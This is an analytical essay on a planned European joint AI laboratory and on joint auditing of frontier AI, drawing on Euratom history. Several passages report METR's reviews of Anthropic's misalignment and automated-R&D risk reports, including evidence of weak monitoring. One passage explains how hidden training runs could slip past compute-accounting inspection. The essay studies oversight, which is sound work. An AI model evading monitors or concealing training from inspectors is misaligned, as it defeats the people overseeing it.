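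EFAI's billion is very little compared with what the leading companies raise and spend. In 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of 40 billion dollars. Alphabet's capital spending that year, mostly on servers and data centres, was about 91 billion dollars, so it spent the equivalent of EFAI's billion in less than five days. The gap is wider now. Even Mistral, which is small by American standards, raised 1.7 billion euros in September 2025. CERN, which doesn't have to outbid technology companies for staff, spends more than a billion Swiss francs every year.

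The participating countries also plan to provide time on public computers, which the billion euros may or may not include. The amount is 100 million GPU hours a year for five years. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most of the work in training AI, and one chip running for one hour makes one GPU hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the promise equals

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips

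running day and night. If renting a chip costs 2 euros an hour, this is worth 200 million euros a year, slightly more than the private money.

Meta used about 31 million GPU hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, and EFAI's allocation would be enough to repeat that run three times a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using only 2.8 million hours for the final training run of its V3 model in December 2024, which EFAI could repeat 35 times a year. Newer chips do much more work in an hour, so EFAI may be able to do more than these comparisons suggest. However, companies also use a great deal of computing on experiments before the final run, and such experiments would be most of EFAI's work. The allocation is therefore generous for trying out new ideas and might be enough to train one large model, but it would not let EFAI test as many ideas as a leading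 company can.

How the countries deliver the computing time may matter as much as the total. Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips linked by very fast connections. If each of the seven countries supplied an equal share from its own machines, EFAI would have about 1,600 chips in each country. This would suit many small experiments but make one large run difficult. ITER's members cause a similar problem by contributing parts instead of money. EFAI could avoid it by asking for its hours in large blocks on one or two machines, if the host countries were willing to make their other users wait.

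### Seven gigafactories and 76 proposals

European governments are already competing over where to put AI computers. The EU wants to support up to seven "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. When the Commission asked for expressions of interest in 2025, it received 76, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. Poland and the three Baltic states put forward a joint plan, while Spain and Portugal each promoted their own sites. Large German companies, including Schwarz and Deutsche Telekom, tried and failed to agree on a joint bid.

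The formal competition opened in July 2026, with rules that divide the funding among several projects. According to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*, up to four projects could get as much as 500 million euros each from the EU, and three larger ones up to a billion each. Eighteen countries signed an agreement to buy the computing capacity jointly. Bids closed on 12 November, and decisions are expected around the start of 2027, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website.

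Reported funding figures range from about 1 billion to 30 billion euros, mostly because they cover different things. The 30 billion in many headlines is the total investment the EU hopes for, including private money. The maximum grants add up to 5 billion, which matches the EU contribution in Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. Member states would presumably provide about as much again, which would give the 10 billion of public money in eWeek's title. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, put the amount committed in July at only about 1 billion. France planned to contribute 100 million.

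This contest has seven prizes, so it should be less bitter than the ones over CERN's accelerator or JET, where one country won everything. Ministers will surely still try to bargain, but they have less room to do so because consortia submit bids under published rules. Location also matters less to users, because an AI researcher in Warsaw can use a computer in Finland remotely, whereas physicists had to travel to CERN's accelerator. The host still gains construction work and some legal control over the machine, but it also has to find the electricity.

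EFAI will have only one official seat, and its researchers may matter more to the host than its computers. If it succeeds in keeping talent in Europe, the city with its main office will get most of that talent and probably most of the new companies. The gigafactory decisions should come a few months before EFAI opens, and a government that has just lost a gigafactory bid may well ask for the laboratory as compensation. EFAI could split its staff among several cities, but Guéron's warning about spreading a centre too thin would apply.

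### Mistral, Schwarz and AMD

Mistral is the obvious national champion for EFAI to worry about. It has been close to the French government for years, and a photograph in Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* shows its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, at the Élysée for a working session on the day EFAI began. The next day President Emmanuel Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a separate pledge by eight large companies to work together on AI. The eight include Mistral, Airbus and BMW, and their projects could be worth up to 150 billion euros a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026).

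Mistral thus has a commercial project with government backing, while EFAI takes on the long-term research. Mistral has also joined Nvidia and Google DeepMind in pledging support for RAISE, a Commission scheme that gives scientists better access to AI, as The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reported in October. Neither fact shows what Mistral thinks of EFAI. Mistral could benefit from free research and a larger supply of trained people. It could also lose staff to a public laboratory that pays well, and the threat would be greater if EFAI began releasing finished models that customers could use instead of Mistral's.

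The companies that have agreed to pay have interests too. Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, sells cloud computing and in late 2025 announced an 11 billion euro data centre in eastern Germany. The Schwarz group also invested in Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, in 2023. AMD is an American chip company trying to take customers from Nvidia. According to Rißka, in *LUMI AI Factory*, it is supplying the chips for a 388 million euro public supercomputer in Finland, due to start in 2027, and for another large one in France. If EFAI's researchers write their software for AMD's chips, other European laboratories will find those chips easier to adopt.

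None of this has to harm the research. Making interested companies into partners is roughly what worked at Urenco, and a chip company that wants its product to look good will lend EFAI skilled engineers. But having these partners complicates the claim to sovereignty, since one founding partner is American and could come under American export rules. It also adds a second set of demands for a fair return. The same billion euros would have to satisfy governments that may want jobs and contracts in their own countries, Schwarz, which wants cloud customers, and AMD, which wants orders.

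### EFAI against the six conditions

The scores below describe EFAI a few days after its launch, so several could change when the Commission approves the statutes.

| Condition | Evidence so far | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsettled mission | Broad aims, no particular project that the staff could finish | Yes |
| Rival industry or agency | Mistral sells current models, and a Paris company works on alternatives to them | Partly |
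| Results one nation can capture | Open science helps, but the seat and the new companies will be somewhere | Undecided (site and ownership) |
| Budget veto | Five-year commitments, no approved voting rules, dependence on a few private partners | Undecided (votes) |
| Better options at home | Members fund their own AI computing, though none has a world-leading laboratory | Partly |
| Field outpaces laboratory | Far richer companies also look for new methods | Likely |

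The unsettled mission is the worst of these and the easiest to fix. EFAI's first research programme could name a machine to build or a scientific question to answer, and set a date by which outsiders could judge the result. Without that, the founders' different hopes for EFAI will probably emerge at the first budget review, as happened at Euratom.

Germany illustrates the options members have at home. On 19 October 2026, six weeks before EFAI's launch, its government announced an agreement with Nvidia to bring more AI chips to the country, reportedly for at least 100 million euros. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) considered the agreement useful but no substitute for European hardware and software. They thought Europe had its best chance of catching up in specific applications. If they are right, governments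 may gain more by supporting their own companies' applications than by waiting for EFAI.

EFAI has some advantages that Ispra lacked. Reluctant EU countries never had to join. The main commitments run for five years, so members should not have to fight over money every year. If the laboratory disappoints them, they can stop lending computers, and they will have no reactor to maintain. But members who can leave easily may not try very hard to repair a project in trouble. EFAI is therefore more likely than Ispra to close quickly rather than linger for years without a programme.

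### If the United States or China joined

None of EFAI's seven members leads the world in AI. This makes cooperation easier in one respect, because none of them can leave and build something better alone. A joint laboratory that included the United States would find cooperation harder in that respect, because the United States could.

Suppose a country thinks it has a probability *p* of building the first very powerful AI by itself and having it turn out well. A joint project would succeed with probability *q* and give that country a share *s* of the benefits. Counting only these benefits, it does at least as well by joining if

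*s* × *q* ≥ *p*

If a joint project has a 90 per cent chance of success, a small country with a 1 per cent chance of succeeding alone would accept just over 1 per cent of the benefits. A leader that rated its own chance at 60 per cent would need two thirds. MacAskill's design offers the United States roughly half, so joining would be worthwhile only if the Americans put their chance of succeeding alone at 45 per cent or less.

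Fear of an accident could lower that figure. An American government might believe that its companies had an 80 per cent chance of getting there first but, if they did, only an even chance of having done so safely. Then *p* would be 40 per cent, and half of a safer joint project would be the better deal. The argument for American membership therefore depends less on money than on persuading Washington that the race is dangerous and that a joint project would be safer. The calculation also treats the country as a single decision-maker, although American companies own the leading models and would not all share their government's view.

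The United States depends on foreign companies for AI, much as it needed foreign ground stations for Intelsat. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. But American companies can already buy both, so the suppliers' governments would gain bargaining power only by threatening to withhold them, which would be much more hostile than anything the Europeans tried in 1964.

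China and the United States share one large laboratory, ITER, but it works on fusion power, which is not yet sold commercially. AI already has military uses, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A joint AI laboratory would have to give Chinese researchers access to computers that American law keeps from Chinese companies. Each side would also worry about the other taking knowledge home, as Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. Nau's argument about similar governments makes the prospects look even worse, because the two countries are the closest to equals and so the most direct competitors.

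Their membership would nevertheless do more for safety than anyone else's. If both worked only through the joint laboratory, neither would have to neglect safety for fear of the other getting ahead. A European laboratory could not remove that pressure, however well its members got along. EFAI's founders can cooperate partly because they are all behind, but being behind also means that their restraint would do little to slow the leading countries.

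## Joint laboratories to audit frontier AI

A joint laboratory that audits AI models does not have to catch up with the leading companies, which is the most expensive problem for one that builds them. Its difficulty is getting access to the companies' models, records and staff. Euratom's treaty also made the Commission an inspector, so it had a similar problem with nuclear sites. Euratom did better at inspecting than at building reactors, although it lost its first serious dispute.

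### De Gaulle and the inspectors

The Euratom treaty requires the Commission to check that nobody diverts uranium, plutonium or ores from their declared uses. Operators keep accounts of their material, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. The inspectors may enter any place, see any data and question anyone who works with the material. If an operator turns them away, the Commission can ask the Court of Justice for an order. The Commission can also impose penalties, from a warning to taking the material away. These powers are far stronger than those AI auditors have under the voluntary agreements they mostly rely on.

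Under the treaty's defence exception, inspectors may not check material that a country is processing for military use or keeping at a military site. France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, using plutonium from Marcoule. The reactors there also generated some electricity, so civil and military work were hard to separate.

Hirsch lost the presidency of Euratom after a dispute that began in 1961, when de Gaulle refused to open French sites to its inspectors. Hirsch, who was French, insisted on the Commission's right to inspect them. France could not dismiss him, but his term was about to end, and all six governments had to agree on each appointment. De Gaulle declined to renew his term, and the other five governments accepted Châtenet as Hirsch's replacement. France got its way without going to court or changing the treaty. The inspectors didn't need the Council's permission to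 enter a site, but the president, who decided how hard to press for access, needed every government's support to keep the job.

Inspection survived anyway, partly because of American uranium. Under its 1958 agreement with Euratom, the United States supplied enriched fuel and let Euratom's inspectors check how Europeans used it, instead of sending its own. An electricity company that wanted the fuel had to accept inspection, and its government had a reason to keep the inspectors credible in Washington. In 1973 Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, so that the agency could verify Euratom's findings.

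Euratom now inspects civil plants in France too, including the reprocessing plant at La Hague, where JRC scientists analyse samples on site. Euratom has also punished a company in a large member state. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel factory at Lingen under outside administration for four months after the factory shipped uranium to the United States without properly accounting for it.

So inspection worked where members had already agreed to give up secrecy, while French military sites stayed closed. This is discouraging for AI, because the same model can write software for a bank and find weaknesses in an enemy's computers, and a government cannot physically separate the model's military capabilities from its civilian ones.

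### Ispra after the reactors

The 1973 programme shifted the JRC from industrial reactors to safety research, measurement and public services. ESSOR, the test reactor for ORGEL, closed in 1983. Ispra's scientists later simulated reactor accidents, tested solar panels and used satellite images to check farmers' claims for European subsidies.

Later evaluations of the nuclear work are favourable. In *Interim Evaluation of the Direct Actions*, Poncelet, Ahnert Iglesias and colleagues, outside experts who visited all four original sites, concluded that the JRC had performed well from 2014. More than 15 per cent of its publications were among the most-cited tenth in nuclear science, about one and a half times the world average. But Poncelet ran the nuclear industry's European trade association, and citations mainly show that other scientists find the work useful. The panel also asked the JRC to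 demonstrate its cost-effectiveness, which suggests that nobody had yet done so convincingly.

The European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation of the Euratom Research and Training Programme 2014-2020* (2024) gives more evidence that the Joint Research Centre (JRC) was of practical use. The JRC helped Euratom's inspectors, produced reference materials that let laboratories compare measurements of radioactivity, and trained more than 1,600 police and other front-line officers to detect and trace nuclear material. Researchers from 84 institutions used its facilities. The Commission was evaluating its own laboratory, though independent experts helped.

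Some of Ispra's best work shows the limits of an auditor that cannot enforce its findings. In 2011 its researchers correctly reported that diesel cars on real roads emitted roughly two to four times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, but little changed. National authorities were responsible for approving the cars, and several had large domestic carmakers to protect. American regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating software in September 2015, and a European Parliament inquiry later criticised both the Commission and national governments for moving too slowly.

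Since 2023 the JRC has also run the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which helps the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its staff study how large platforms recommend posts and videos, and whether the companies describe their own systems accurately. The Commission can demand data and explanations from a platform and fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. No national government can veto an investigation. It also helps that most of the largest platforms are American or Chinese, so European governments have few companies of their own to protect.

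The JRC has clearly recovered from its stall, since it has an agreed programme and people who use its results. It employs about 2,700 people, more than the six governments had planned for at the height of Euratom's ambitions. But its main customer is now the Commission, and it no longer tries to give Europe an industry, which would have disappointed the governments of 1957. Measurement still seems a better use of a shared laboratory because every member can use the results, although the members accepted this role only after years of deadlock.

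### Ten institutes and three joint tests

Joint auditing of AI has so far happened through a network of national bodies. In November 2024 ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Of EFAI's seven founding countries, France has its own seat and the other six take part through the EU.

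In December 2025 the network's members changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety" and describes the work more accurately, since the network mostly compares testing methods.

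In the first joint test, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B three standard tests, covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, they met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the answers, to see how these affected the scores. They also ran the model on two testing platforms. Meta had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so nobody needed special permission.

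The second test checked whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not list the United States among the participants. The teams put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models with public weights, in ten languages from English to Telugu. Safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of using another AI model to mark the answers also varied, so an automatic test may miss failures a human speaker would notice.

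The third, described in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), covered AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. The teams looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. They included some models whose weights are not public, but their main aim was to learn how to run such tests, so the results provide little evidence of how dangerous any model was.

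In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), summarises the advice, which is to define what the test is for, make results comparable, keep proper logs, and try hard enough to bring out what a model can do. A weak attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless. NAAIMES (2026) hopes that businesses as well as governments will use better evaluations when deciding how to adopt AI.

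The network cannot require companies to show it anything. Companies give national institutes access to unreleased models through separate, mostly voluntary agreements. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. These tests are the closest thing so far to a joint audit of a frontier model, and they involved two close allies that already shared intelligence.

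National interests extend even to the technical work. NIST (2026), the American institute's parent agency, announced that the institute will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for good measurement science. This is normal for a government body, but an outsider might wonder how the institute would vote on publishing a damaging result about an American company.

The members thus do their most important testing at home, which is one of the signs of a stall. But calling the network stalled would be unfair, because it has no laboratory or large budget to waste and has produced roughly what it now promises. It resembles early Geel more than early Ispra.

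### What METR saw at Anthropic

Private audits show the problems a joint laboratory would face once a company gave it access. METR is a non-profit in California that evaluates frontier models. In October 2026 it reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had published in August. That part covered misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

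Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They did not think the company's safeguards or training had established that the risk was low, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

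The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The public learned about the difference only because the company let outsiders compare the two versions and publish their review.

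Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic had announced better terms for future work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that six METR employees would work in Anthropic's offices with access much like that of its own staff, and that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company still could not publish everything because some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

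METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In November, Anthropic used its right to make redactions and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing. Better access gave METR more evidence, but readers had to rely more on its judgment because they could not see much of that evidence.

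The earlier public report shows why the missing evidence matters. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's private estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was not false, but it sounded more reassuring than the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

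Redactions are not always this extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond the cases it noted. Reviews can also improve what companies publish. After an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version.

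More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), under which evaluators would keep full editorial control, no AI company would own them, and their pay would not depend on what they find. Several evaluating organisations would also work inside each company, so that they could disagree in public. An intergovernmental laboratory would easily meet the conditions on ownership and pay, but secrecy would be a problem. A company that redacts evidence to keep it from competitors won't want officials from ten countries reading it, but a government that can't see the evidence has to trust the laboratory, as METR's readers have to trust METR.

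### An IAEA for AI

The best-known proposal for a stronger body is modeled on the IAEA. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, took up the idea in 2023, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have called for something similar. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) develops the idea into a detailed design for an International AI Agency.

The agency would set safety standards, monitor whether companies and countries followed them, and help members get access to AI and its benefits. The last task copies a bargain at the IAEA, which promotes nuclear energy as well as inspecting it, so that countries with no dangerous material have a reason to join. Belfield proposes building the agency in five steps:

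1. National institutes test the next generation of frontier models.
2. They share data and develop common methods.
3. Governments agree on safeguards at the international AI summits.
4. The agency checks compliance, first by comparing companies' promises with what they do and later by monitoring computers remotely.
5. Inspectors visit data centres in a trial.

The first step has happened, and the second has partly happened through NAAIMES. The later steps require governments to accept obligations, something they have mostly avoided doing.

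To make countries cooperate, Belfield would let only those with approved rules import the most advanced AI chips. American uranium sustained Euratom's inspections in a similar way, but the United States did not have to open its own reactors in return for selling fuel to Europe. Chip controls would leave the same gap, because the United States today has both the leading chip designers and most of the leading AI companies. Withholding chips would put pressure on almost every country except the United States, whose models most need inspecting.

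Critics object that governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is, whereas they did agree about the bomb. Belfield replies that testing will produce evidence of the danger. That is reasonable, although the diesel case suggests governments can ignore evidence for years. Critics also object that software is intangible. Belfield answers that training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which inspectors can find and monitor as they do enrichment plants.

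The comparison with enrichment is weaker than it looks. Nuclear inspectors rely on bookkeeping:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the amount of uranium unaccounted for is well above the measurement error, somebody has to explain where it went. This check works because uranium that leaves a plant is no longer there. But a thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so stocktaking would not reveal the theft.

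Inspectors could keep accounts of computing time instead. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip hours a year. A hidden training run as large as DeepSeek's for V3 would use only 0.3 per cent of that, so an inspector would need very precise accounts to notice it. A run as large as Meta's for Llama 3.1 would use 3.5 per cent and be easier to spot. Belfield acknowledges that the design would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, and the difference in computing time between these two models suggests they can.

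The IAEA failed to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre and checked the material Iraq had declared, but Iraq was working on a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The agency later gained wider rights of access. An AI agency that tested only the models a company chose to declare could make the same mistake.

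Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a milder version in 2023, an organisation that would certify each country's rules instead of inspecting companies itself. Governments would find this easier to accept, but each would inspect its own companies, and it has the most reason to be lenient with them.

### The six conditions without a product

An audit laboratory does well on the first condition, a settled mission. Staff can finish a task such as finding out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and there will always be another model to test. The mission becomes less clear when members ask whether a model is safe enough to release, because the answer depends on how much risk they will accept. The laboratory could leave that decision to governments, as Geel leaves others to decide what to do with its measurements.

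A joint audit laboratory also has little to sell. Its findings, like Geel's measurements, would be useful to every member at once, and no member would lose a market if the laboratory did its work well. But in the simple model of a member's vote, *d* is now the harm a bad finding does to a government's own company. That harm would be large for the United States, perhaps large for France because of Mistral, and close to zero for Kenya. Members would therefore agree easily on testing in general but disagree about particular tests.

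One country can capture what auditors learn during an audit more easily than it can capture the findings. An engineer who has seen how a company trains its best model could take that knowledge home, and a seconded official might feel obliged to. Chatham House also warns that evaluators may need to copy a model to test it properly, which would give thieves another target. It suggests that research into how models work internally may not need the newest ones, so a joint laboratory could do some of it without asking for secrets.

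The budget is a minor risk to a joint audit laboratory. Testing models costs far less than training them, and if the work cost 100 million euros a year, ten members could pay 10 million each. Few governments would start a long dispute over that amount, and majority voting would keep those that did from blocking the budget. A veto over access to the models is much more dangerous, and a company or its government can have one even without a vote in the laboratory's council.

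Some members could also manage much better than others without a joint laboratory. Britain and the United States have institutes with their own access to frontier models, so they would gain the least from a joint laboratory and contribute the most to it. Smaller members would gain a lot but have little to offer. If Nau is right, this inequality could help the members found a laboratory, provided the stronger ones get something in return, such as control over how it tests models.

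Speed is a problem even for a body that does not build models. The network took 20 months after its founding to finish its first guidance document, and companies now release important models every few months. An auditor does not need to match that pace in everything, but a result is of little use if it arrives after the model's successor. French evaluators in the network recommend first identifying the decision a test will inform and starting with quick checks, which would help.

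A joint auditor is therefore unlikely to stall over money or purpose, as Ispra did. It is more likely to stall because companies keep showing their unreleased models to someone else. Its members would still fund it, and it would publish sensible methods, but it would test only models that anyone can download.

### A request to test an unreleased model

Suppose ten governments set up an audit laboratory, and it asks an American company for four weeks of access to a model the company plans to release in two months. The audit team, which includes British, French and Japanese staff, wants to see the model's internals and training records. Everyone involved supports auditing in principle but has a reason to refuse this request.

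| Party | Reason to refuse | What might change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The launch could slip, and its methods could reach competitors | A law that makes testing a condition of sale |
| The US government | Foreign officials would learn what the model can do in cyberattacks | Security-cleared staff, with the most sensitive tests left to the American institute |
| The British government | Its institute might have to share access that it now gets alone | A guarantee that it can keep its own agreement |
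| The French government | Mistral would have to accept the same inspection later | Proof that American companies accept it first |
| The joint laboratory | It might have to put its name to a result it cannot explain | A right to publish its conclusions and state what the company withheld |

The company's fear of leaks grows with the number of partners. If each partner has a 1 per cent chance of leaking something important, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak among ten is

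1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent

The 1 per cent figure is invented, but it shows why a company might work with one trusted institute and refuse ten. The laboratory could reduce the risk by keeping raw evidence with a small team based on the company's premises, as METR's staff now are at Anthropic, and giving member governments only the conclusions.

At Ispra, members that disagreed had to keep paying. If any party refused a joint test of an AI model, the company would release the model without it, which would suit anyone who wanted to avoid the test. An auditor with no legal power would therefore have to persuade every party in the table each time.

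The EU can partly change this. Under its AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a company that refuses. Most companies want to sell in Europe, so the threat is serious. But the law is aimed mainly at models on the European market, and an American company could use a powerful model internally for months before selling it there. The US government might also treat a demand for an unreleased model as an attempt to obtain American technology.

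A smaller trial would be easier to agree on. The American and British institutes have already tested models together before release. They could add one French or Japanese evaluator to their next test and then test a Mistral model on the same terms. The evaluator would work on the company's own machines. If the company accepted three countries but not ten, the laboratory could keep its teams small. If it refused even the third, governments would know before hiring anyone that a joint auditor needed a legal right of access.
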